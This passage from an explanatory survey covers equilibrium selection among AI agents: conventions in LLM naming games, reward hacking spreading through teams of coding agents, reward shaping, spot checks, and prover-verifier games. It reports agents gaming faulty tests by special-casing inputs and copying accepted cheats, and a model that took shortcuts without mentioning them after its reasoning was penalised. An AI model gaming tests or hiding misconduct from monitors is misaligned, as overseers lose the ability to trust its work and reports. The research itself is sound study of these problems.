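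The evidence from laboratory experiments is mixed. Collina and colleagues cite two studies in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents. In a third, prices in markets with both people and AI agents could fall below those in markets with only people, because the people and agents had trouble coordinating.

Adding an independent participant works against collusion here because undercutting is profitable. In the reviewers' game, by contrast, a person using a no-regret strategy would learn to say "good" if their partner always said it.

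## Do bad conventions spread among language-model agents, and can they be reversed?

A group of language-model agents can change its behaviour even while the agents' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Coding agents in a team read each other's work, just as the pricing agents in the previous section read each other's prices, and a change in what they read can be enough to change what they do.

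A *convention* is an arbitrary, unwritten pattern of behaviour that a group shares. A *tipping point*, or critical mass, is the size at which a minority committed to a different pattern can get everyone else to adopt it.

### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a naming game to study whether bad conventions spread among agents and whether they can be reversed. Two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each choose a letter from a list. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. Each agent sees its last five encounters in its prompt but isn't told that it belongs to a group, so it has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to bring about agreement across the group.

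Still, with ten letters to choose from, groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on a single letter within 15 rounds. Groups of older Llama 2 agents took longer.

Every letter has the same payoff, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favours any of them. But some letters became the convention far more often than others. Agents with no history chose almost evenly between Q and M. Ashery and colleagues report that a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, yet all 40 groups of such agents settled on M. So did all 40 Llama 3 groups and 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups. Claude groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.

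The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after one mismatch it nearly always switched. It treated the two letters alike until it had two mismatches in a row. After that, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents then matched on M more often, which reinforced it. Testing a single agent with an empty history would not have revealed the bias.

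Small pilots can also fail to predict which convention a large group will adopt. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible history and used the results to simulate much larger groups choosing between two words. In small groups, whichever word gets ahead early usually wins. In large ones, chance early leads average out, and beyond a certain size every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The favoured word can also change with group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

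Flint and colleagues calculated which outcomes are stable in very large groups. For most pairs of words, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word is stable and the group's starting point determines which one it reaches. In the second case, a group with no history settles on the favoured word, but a group that already uses the other word could keep using it.

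### How many dissenters it takes

Ashery and colleagues next started groups in full agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always used the other. The table shows the smallest share of these committed agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
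| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

A similar experiment with people found a tipping point of about 25%.

Payoffs explain only some of these numbers. An agent that knew which letter every possible partner used would switch once more than half of them used the other one. But agents see only a few encounters, so a run of dissenters can mislead them. If everyone in a large group copies the letter that most of their last five partners used, committed agents need to make up only about 17% of the group to overturn the convention, because each agent they mislead adds to the dissent that others see. With a memory of three encounters, as the Llama 3 agents had, the figure is 11%. Claude's 21% and Llama 3's 13% are close to these figures.

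The other results are harder to explain this way. Agreement on Q is an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would lose 50 points instead of gaining 100, but Llama 3.1 groups abandoned it even without any committed agents. In Llama 2 groups that had settled on M, agents would score more by switching once 12 of the 24 were committed to Q, but it took 16 committed agents to convert the rest within the 30 rounds allowed. Knowing a game's equilibria is therefore not enough to predict which conventions a model will keep.

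Groups can also hold on to a convention when there are no payoffs. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent a list of the others' opinions on a two-sided question and asked which one it supported. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion was usually close to

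½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))].

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to 1 if everyone supports the first. The model's own leaning is *h*, and *β* measures how strongly it follows the majority.

If *β* is above 1 and the members' preference for one opinion is weak enough, a group can stay with the other opinion for a long time. When *β* is 2, for example, this can happen if an agent facing an even split would choose its preferred opinion less than about 74% of the time. It was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues call such states misaligned, but they mean only that the group's opinion goes against its members' own preference, and some of the pairs were harmless, such as cats and dogs.

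Researchers tested whether a group could return to its original opinion by adding stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents and later removing them. Adding 35 stubborn agents reversed the group's opinion on whether to classify people by biological sex or by the gender they identify with, and the reversal lasted after those agents left. On energy policy, the group returned to favouring renewables even when 225 stubborn agents had been added.

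Log-linear learning, described earlier, would give the same formula if agents earned a reward for agreeing. These agents get no such reward but behave as if they did, so observing a group isn't enough to tell whether payoffs sustain its convention.

### Cheating in teams of coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that code could pass only by returning a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and required agents that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

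Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without having seen an example. When the prompt included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

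The effect varied by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, while GPT-5.6-terra's rate rose to 58% from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated. That is far below 94%, but about five times the rate for agents working alone.

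There is less evidence from real deployments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that learned exploits from a message board, but these agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Imitation or equilibrium?

In the naming game, an agent's points depend on what its partner does, but in Vaid's main experiments, the system accepts or rejects a submission based only on that agent's own code, so an agent gains the same amount from cheating no matter how many others cheat.

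An agent that cares only about acceptance should cheat in both cases, so honesty was never an equilibrium for a team of such agents. An agent that cares enough about the rule should be honest in both cases. Neither kind of team has a break-even share, so the jump from 4% to 94% cannot be a move from one equilibrium to another and must come from what the agents read in the record.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission. The effect of the labels fits this explanation, but a self-interested agent might respond the same way, because the label is evidence that cheating succeeds. Vaid also suggests that the record shows agents how to cheat. A working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among lone agents from 4 to 12 out of 60. Copying a cheat that a reviewer has just rejected is harder to explain by any payoff and looks more like imitation.

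The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose all the reviewers in the reviewers' game say "good", and the designer adds some that are always honest. If the others choose whatever earns most against the current mix, none of them will switch to honesty until the honest share passes the break-even point of 73.5%. A minority cannot reach that share, however visible it is, so the designer has to change the payment, for instance to correlated agreement.

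But if the reviewers say "good" only because the record in front of them is full of "good" verdicts, a new payment rule would make no difference unless they read it or the developer trained them on it. Changing the record might be enough to change their verdicts.

A designer can find out which case applies by changing one thing at a time. Vaid changed the record and kept the test the same. In the reverse experiment, the designer would keep an accepted cheat in the record but tell agents that hidden, correct tests will decide whether the system accepts their own code. If agents still cheated, they would be imitating what they saw in the record.

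Both remedies may be necessary if the developer later trains on the team's accepted work. Training could then reinforce a cheat that spread by imitation, and agents might keep using it after the record was gone. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

### Does honesty recover?

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating still rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not control who cheated beyond the first planted cheater, so this comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with labels.

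The silent honest agents may have increased cheating, because their correct code visibly failed the faulty test. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the test, cheating was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Changing how the agents were linked had less effect. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

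Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. A second teammate's warning also helped. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated if no teammate objected, 12 if one did and 2 if two did.

Removing the earlier conversation did more to restore honesty. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The problem itself also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on their second problem.

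Honest work can also crowd out cheats if enough of it succeeds. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) set up chains in which each agent saw several passing submissions from the agent before it. An agent trained to cheat took part only in the first step. Genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but cheats often persisted on tasks an agent could solve honestly no more than half the time. In Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, one kind of cheat became more common, and the justifications for it became more persuasive.

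Cheats spread more easily on harder problems because fewer honest solutions pass. While cheats are rare, the probability that an agent shown *k* submissions sees a cheat is about *k* times the cheats' share of passing work. If the agent then cheats with probability *θ*, and agents that see no cheat solve the problem with probability *u*, that share is multiplied by about *kθ*/*u* at each step. With five submissions and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 0.63 if agents can solve 80% of the problems, so cheats die out. If they can solve only 30%, it is 1.67, and cheats spread. In Vaid's experiments, no honest solution could pass, so every passing submission was a cheat.

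The models also ranked differently than in Vaid's experiments, where the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model did not. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. A model that resists one kind of cheat may not resist another. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of cheats delivered, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

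Prevention looks easier than reversal. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to spread them, such as a devotion to whales or a belief in AI supremacy. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and few agents adopted either kind when the first agent with the idea could reach the team only through one intermediary. A short warning in the system prompt, read before agents encountered the idea, made them almost immune to it.

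## Can reward shaping move training to the honest equilibrium?

Besides giving agents warnings and cleaner records to read, a designer can change their rewards. *Reward shaping* means adding bonuses or penalties to the original reward to guide learning. Some kinds of shaping leave every equilibrium in place and affect only which one the learners find. Other kinds change the game so that a bad equilibrium yields less reward or no longer exists.

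### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy for a single learner. The designer gives each state of the task a number Φ, called its potential. A learner that moves from state *s* to state *s*′ then receives an extra

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

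where *γ* is the weight on reward one step later. Any other added reward can make a bad policy the best one in some task.

This form is safe because the bonuses cancel. If *γ* is 1 and a learner passes through states with potentials of 5, 10 and 15 before returning to the first, it receives bonuses of 5, 5 and −10, which sum to zero. Without this cancellation, a learner can loop through the same states to collect a bonus repeatedly, as happened in a 1998 bicycle simulation that Devlin and Kudenko (2011) cite in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*.

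Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents. Over a whole run, the bonuses change an agent's total reward by minus the value of Φ at the starting state, whatever the agent does. Its best responses to the other agents therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

The agents may still learn a different equilibrium. In Devlin and Kudenko's test game, one agent first chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents pick one of two actions and get 10 if they match or −10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action.

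| Extra reward | Result for Q-learning agents |
|---|---|
| None | Matched 72% of the time |
| Potentials that favour matching | Matched 100% of the time |
| Potentials that favour mismatching | Took the safe route |
| Bonuses without the potential-based form | Learned to mismatch |

In the last case, the agents received 30 for reaching the mismatch, which raised its payoff from −10 to 20 and created a new equilibrium. The potentials that favoured mismatching couldn't create a new equilibrium, but they did push the agents into the worse of the original ones.

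Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a single Q-learner, adding the bonuses has the same effect as adding the potentials to its starting estimates of future reward. Devlin and Kudenko proved the same for several agents. Potential-based shaping is therefore another way of choosing where learning starts.

Reward shaping cannot help in the reviewers' game as it stands, because each reviewer makes only one decision per item and the bonus is the same for every verdict. In a longer review, the designer could use shaping by giving a higher potential to the state in which the reviewer has run the code's tests. The reviewer would gain a bonus for running the tests and lose it on giving a verdict.

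Even then, the shaping might not affect a language model. Policy-gradient training often weights each step by the total reward that follows it. If *γ* is 1 and the potential is zero once the item is finished, the bonuses from any step onward add up to minus the potential of the state at that step, whatever the model does next, so the update is on average the same as without shaping. To move such a model to honesty, a designer generally has to change the payoffs.

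### Paying for some verdicts by their accuracy

Suppose the designer can find out the true quality of some of the code, perhaps by having an expert examine it. With probability *p*, a reviewer earns 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if not. Otherwise, the usual payment for agreement applies. On checked items, honesty earns 0.8 and always saying "good" earns 0.5. If a share *x* of the partners is honest and the rest always say "good", honesty's advantage is

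(1 − *p*)(0.68*x* − 0.5) + 0.3*p*.

| Share of verdicts checked | Break-even share | Pay if both are honest | Pay if both always say "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.5% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 68.6% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 35% | 49.8% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 52% | 25.7% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 62.5% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Honesty becomes risk dominant when the designer checks about 35% of verdicts, and it earns a higher reward than the constant answer at about 52%. To make honesty the better-rewarded choice from any starting point, the designer has to check 62.5%, which is a lot for a scheme that was supposed to save the designer from examining the code. Removing the equilibrium in which both reviewers reverse their impressions requires checking only 37.5%.

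The designer can check less often by giving a larger reward for correct verdicts on checked items. With 20% of verdicts checked, honesty is better rewarded from any starting point if a correct verdict earns about 6.7 instead of 1. With 5% checked, the reward has to be about 32. But large, rare rewards make training noisier, so a real run might need many more samples to benefit.

All these figures assume that reviewers can't tell which items the designer will check. If they can tell, they can review those items honestly and say "good" to everything else.

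### Are spot checks better without peer prediction?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a designer who can check some reports should give every unchecked report the same fixed reward instead of comparing unchecked reports with each other. A reviewer's reward then doesn't depend on its partner, and honesty's advantage is 0.3*p* however many of the others are honest. If honest reviewing takes no effort, any amount of checking, however small, makes honesty the better strategy.

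Now suppose, as before, that forming an impression costs 0.05.

| Payment for unchecked verdicts | Checks needed for honesty to pay more than "always good" when everyone does the same | Checks needed for honesty to pay whatever the partner does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 17% | 17% |
| Payment for agreement | 60% | 69% |

Correlated agreement, which pays only for agreement beyond chance, does better than the simple payment when reviewers might always give the same answer. But if reviewers can coordinate on a cue, such as whether a file has an even number of lines, it needs the same 60% and 69% as the simple payment, while the fixed amount still needs only 17%.

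Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this comparison. If participants can all see a cue that takes no effort to observe and is unrelated to quality, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium under peer prediction takes at least as much checking as making honesty every participant's best choice under fixed pay. This holds for nearly all the schemes they examined that don't require the designer to know how common each impression is. Checks under fixed pay only have to outweigh the effort of reviewing, while checks under peer prediction also have to outweigh what participants earn by following the cue together.

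They also prove that, without outside checks, no scheme of this kind can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. Suppose a scheme can get participants to report either of two features of an item. If reporting one feature earns a higher reward, the scheme fails whenever the designer wanted the other. If both earn the same reward, it fails whenever the designer wanted the one that takes more effort to observe.

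However, fixed pay gives every unchecked verdict the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them and is in effect trained only on the checked ones. Agreement payments can make the unchecked verdicts useful for training too. With 5% of verdicts checked, no effort cost and nearly all reviewers honest, honesty's advantage is 0.186 under the agreement payment and 0.015 under fixed pay. But when the share of honest reviewers is below the break-even point of 71%, the agreement payment pushes reviewers away from honesty, while fixed pay still pushes them weakly towards it. The better choice therefore depends on how honest the starting policy is.

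A scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe, arranges student graders in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn rewards through peer prediction. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer's incentives are strong enough.

In the reviewers' game, the designer could check 5% of the first reviewer's verdicts, give a fixed reward for the rest, and reward the second reviewer for matching the first. The first reviewer then does best by being honest, whatever the second does. The second gets 0.68 for honesty and 0.5 for a constant answer, so no bad equilibrium remains. This works only if the reviewers can learn different strategies. If both are copies of one model that has no information about its role, training averages their incentives, and honesty again grows only if its starting share is above about 71%.

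### Rewards that help agents take a risk

Much of the research on steering agents between equilibria concerns stag hunts, where the better equilibrium is the risky one. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, make agents care about each other's rewards. An agent with prosociality *α* maximises

(1 − *α*) × own reward + *α* × partner's reward.

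In the stag hunt described earlier, a selfish hunter should hunt stag only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do so. When *α* is 0.5, the threshold falls to 25%, because a hunter who chases hare also counts the partner's loss. When *α* is above 0.75, hunting stag is always the better choice. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag equilibrium's basin of attraction grows as either player becomes more prosocial.

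In the simplest two-player stag hunt tested, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Changing one agent helped little in a grid version where the stag chases the nearest hunter, because even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag. Larger groups were harder to influence. When five agents were linked in a star, making the central agent prosocial helped a great deal, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when every agent was linked to every other. In a game where the lowest effort determined the group's result, agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

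Prosocial rewards have no effect in the reviewers' game, because the reviewers always receive the same payment as each other, so any weighted average of their two rewards equals the original reward. Between sellers, prosocial rewards would be harmful, since two firms that maximise their joint profit would charge the monopoly price without needing any threats. The averaged reward leaves out the designer's interests in the first case and the customers' interests in the second.

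Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) show in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* that ordinary policy gradient rarely finds a risky equilibrium. In one of their stag hunts, two stag hunters earn 4 each, two hare hunters earn 1 each, and a lone stag hunter loses 100 while the other player earns 3. If the players' starting probabilities of hunting stag are random, the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is at most 2%. By the same reasoning, if the two reviewers' starting probabilities of honesty are random, both are below 73.5% in 54% of cases, and the reviewers then end up always saying "good".

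Their remedy is to train agents under many randomly altered rewards, test the resulting strategies in the original game, and continue training the best one under the original rewards. In any two-player stag hunt, the probability that at least one of *N* random payoff tables leads to the stag equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, which is over 99% for ten tables.

Tang and colleagues also tried this on grid games and on Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells. In one version of Agar.io, ordinary training of a whole population of agents produced an average reward of 3.3. Training with the best altered reward, which removed the bonus for eating one's partner, produced 6.0. When the researchers restored the bonus and continued training, the agents reached 8.9 and didn't return to their old strategy. Sharing rewards between agents, as Peysakhovich and Lerer propose,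 was not enough in the more complex games.

A temporary change in rewards can be enough to move training to the honest equilibrium. Suppose a pool of reviewers starts 60% honest. Without checks, honesty dies out. If the designer checks 35% of verdicts, honesty reaches 80% after about 12 of the replicator-dynamics time units used earlier. The designer can then stop checking, because 80% is above the original break-even share and honesty continues to grow. The bad equilibrium still exists, so the designer would need to watch for a return to it and could add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its new, honest behaviour.

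Choosing the strategy with the highest reward would not select the honest one here, because two reviewers who always say "good" earn the most. The designer would have to choose by accuracy on a set of items with trusted answers.

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) keeps the rewards the same and changes what the agents assume about each other. Each agent evaluates an action as if the others will respond in the way that gives it the highest reward. In the paper's stag hunt, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 2.5 if the partner chooses at random. Under the optimistic assumption, stag is worth 4 and hare 3, so the agent learns to hunt stag even if its partner currently never does.

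The method reached the best equilibrium in every small matrix game tested, and it was the only method in the comparison that solved all three grid tasks. It becomes impractical with many agents because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. An approximation made larger groups possible but reached a worse equilibrium in a three-agent game.

With this optimism, training would move the reviewers towards a constant answer even if 99% of them started out honest. An honest reviewer can expect at most 0.68 from any partner, while one that always says "good" can expect 1 from a partner that does the same. Wang and Wu's later exploration rule has the same problem. All these methods work only if the rewards already measure what the designer wants.

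### Penalties for exploitation and collusion

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to put more of the designer's interests into the reward for language models. Their objective is the model's payoff minus three weighted penalties:

- **Exploitability** measures how much more than a fair benchmark a set of adversaries earns against the model.
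- **Collusion risk** measures how often the model joins in harmful coordination with a partner that invites it.
- **Externality cost** measures other harm, such as failed negotiations or an auction that gives the item to the wrong bidder.

They trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, first to imitate expert strategies and then to maximise this objective. The five games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an auction, two kinds of negotiation and Kuhn poker, a simple three-card version of poker. The table gives the objective's value at each stage, using the best version from the final stage. It omits Gemma's prisoner's dilemma results because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for them.

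| Game | Model | Original model | After imitation | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | −13.11 | −7.89 | −1.85 |
| Auction | Gemma | −2.05 | −1.05 | −0.90 |
| Auction | Qwen | −2.86 | −1.78 | −1.20 |
| Negotiation over one item | Gemma | −1.32 | −3.34 | −2.01 |
| Negotiation over one item | Qwen | −4.98 | −3.20 | −0.74 |
| Negotiation over several items | Gemma | −0.32 | −2.77 | 2.19 |
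| Negotiation over several items | Qwen | −1.28 | −2.23 | −1.97 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | −1.40 | −0.93 | −0.38 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | −3.69 | −3.14 | −1.71 |

Full training improved on the original model in seven of these nine cases. The largest improvement was in Gemma's negotiation over several items, where its payoff also rose by 81%. Imitation training had made Gemma concede too much, and the final stage corrected this. But Qwen became easier to exploit in the same game. In poker, Qwen's score fell to −4.60 by the end of training, well below its starting score.

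It is unclear whether the penalties caused the improvements. The training method compares several attempts at a game and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, they are 1 above and 1 below average. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from both doesn't change those differences, so a penalty shared by every attempt in the group doesn't affect what the model learns.

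Arumugam and colleagues point out that a penalty shared by every attempt cancels when the attempts are compared, and say they avoid this by measuring exploitability separately for each attempt. Yet their reward formula and printed algorithm both subtract the same penalty from every attempt. The algorithm compares attempts round by round, but the penalty still cancels. If the code follows the algorithm, the gains came from ordinary training on payoffs. A comparison with a model trained on payoffs alone would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

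The opponents also followed fixed, scripted strategies, so the experiments tested how a model responds to such opponents. They provide little evidence about which equilibrium two models would reach if both were learning.

### When a penalty favours hidden misconduct

A penalty has to be based on something the designer can measure, and agents may learn to avoid being caught by the measurement instead of stopping the misconduct. Suppose the designer notices that reviewers always say "good" and fines any reviewer that gives the same verdict to a whole batch of items, with the fine averaging 0.6 per item. If a reviewer's partner always says "good", the reviewer now earns 0.4 by doing the same and 0.5 by switching to honesty, so always saying "good" is no longer an equilibrium.

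Reviewers who say "good" only when a file has an even number of lines escape the fine because half their verdicts are "bad", and they still earn 1 when they meet each other. Both they and the honest reviewers become more common as the constant answer dies out. Under replicator dynamics, honest reviewers take over only if they outnumber the line-counters by more than about 2.8 to 1 when the fine begins. Otherwise the line-counters take over, and the designer's measure shows complete success even though the fine has replaced an obvious form of collusion with one that is much harder to spot.

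Google reports a similar effect in a real training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

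This is an analogy to equilibrium selection and doesn't prove that penalties select hidden equilibria. Google describes one model learning under a flawed reward. That model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by not mentioning the shortcut it takes, whatever other models do, so there is no break-even share and no second equilibrium for it to reach. The line-counting reviewers, by contrast, gain only if enough of their partners use the same cue. In both cases, the penalty makes visible misconduct less rewarding and leaves hidden misconduct as rewarding as before.

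Spot checks are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure whether the verdict is right. A reviewer that counts lines is correct on half the checked items, just like one that always says "good", so spot checks put both at the same disadvantage relative to an honest reviewer. The designer doesn't need to know which cue the reviewers are using, or whether they are using one.

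## Can the order of moves remove the bad equilibria?

Besides using bonuses and spot checks to change what participants earn, a designer can change who commits to a strategy first. Most research on this concerns the *prover-verifier game*, which Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021).

The game has two players and a yes-or-no question. The prover is a powerful, untrusted model that sees the question and sends a message. The verifier is a weaker, trusted model that reads the message and estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier gets a higher reward when its estimate is more accurate, while the prover gets a higher reward when that estimate is higher, whatever the right answer is. Their interests therefore align when the right answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

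Suppose the question is whether a program ever crashes. If it does, the prover can send an input that makes it crash. A weak verifier might never have found that input, but it can run the program on it to check. If the program never crashes, the prover has no input that would convince the verifier otherwise.

A good verifier needs two properties, which come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science. It is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is "yes". It is *sound* if no prover can convince it when the right answer is "no". Neither property is enough alone, because a verifier that always says "yes" is complete and one that always says "no" is sound.

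### Who commits first

In an ordinary equilibrium, both players in effect choose at the same time. In a *leader-follower equilibrium*, or Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will play a best response to it.

Commitment alone would not help in the reviewers' game, because a reviewer who led would commit to always saying "good" and the follower would do the same. A verifier makes a better leader because it earns its reward by being right. But the developer can give that reward only on questions with known answers, so this approach needs trusted answers just as spot checks do.

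Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game. The versions differ in when the prover chooses its strategy, when the verifier chooses its own, and when the instance (a question and its answer) appears. A strategy here is a player's full set of network weights, which it would normally use on many questions.

| Order | Is a sound and complete protocol always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What goes wrong |
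|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Instance, then both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flooding |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
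| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The *trivial verifier* appears whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question. It can then pick a strategy that always answers that question correctly without a proof but is useless for any other question.

A small example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows the other two failures. The instance is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The verifier can't see it and has to say whether it is 1. The prover can reveal the instance or stay silent, but it cannot lie. This restriction represents the assumption that false claims have no valid proof. The verifier's loss is −ln of the probability it gives to the right answer, and the prover's loss is −ln of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The verifier's probabilities always stay between 1% and 99%.

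| Prover's average loss | Prover reveals the instance | Prover stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Prover commits first | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Verifier commits first to saying "yes" only when it sees a 1 | 2.31 | 4.61 |

If the prover commits first, it does best by staying silent, because a verifier with no information can do no better than predict 50%. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true. If the verifier commits first to treating silence as a "no", the prover does better by revealing the instance. This commitment also benefits the verifier, since it reduces the verifier's loss from 0.69 to 0.01.

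When the prover and verifier choose at the same time, either outcome can be an equilibrium. If the prover is always silent and the verifier always answers 50%, the prover gains nothing by revealing the instance, because the verifier ignores messages, and the verifier gains nothing by preparing to trust messages, because the prover never sends any. Neither player can fix this *coordination problem* alone.

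### Why a verifier that leads ends up sound and complete

Suppose the verifier has at least one sound and complete strategy. If it commits to that strategy, the prover does best by sending a valid proof whenever one exists, and no message can convince the verifier when none exists. The verifier then answers every question correctly and has zero loss, so a verifier that moves first will never choose a strategy with positive loss.

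Any verifier strategy that is not both sound and complete has a positive loss. If it is incomplete, the right answer to some question is "yes" but no message can convince the verifier. If it is unsound, some message can fool the verifier on a question whose answer is "no", and a prover that chooses after the verifier will send that message. Every equilibrium must therefore be sound and complete. The argument fails when the players choose at the same time, because the verifier then judges a change of strategy against the prover's current behaviour and can't count on the prover to respond better.

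The theorem requires a perfect verifier to be available. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the result can fail when the verifier chooses at random between rules and may make errors. In the paper's counterexample, one kind of question whose correct answer is "yes" is much more common than the other questions. A verifier that minimises its average loss then often says "yes" without good evidence, because it gains more on the common kind than it loses on the rare ones.

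Hammond and Adam-Day restore the link between equilibria and proofs by scoring the players on the worst case for each right answer instead of the average. The approximate verifier-first equilibria are then exactly the valid proof systems, meaning those where the highest chance of a wrong rejection and the highest chance of a wrong acceptance add up to less than 1. But a developer can't measure the worst case over every possible question. They suggest adding an adversary that searches for the hardest questions, or relying on average performance where the problem is regular enough for that to be safe.

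### What gradient training found

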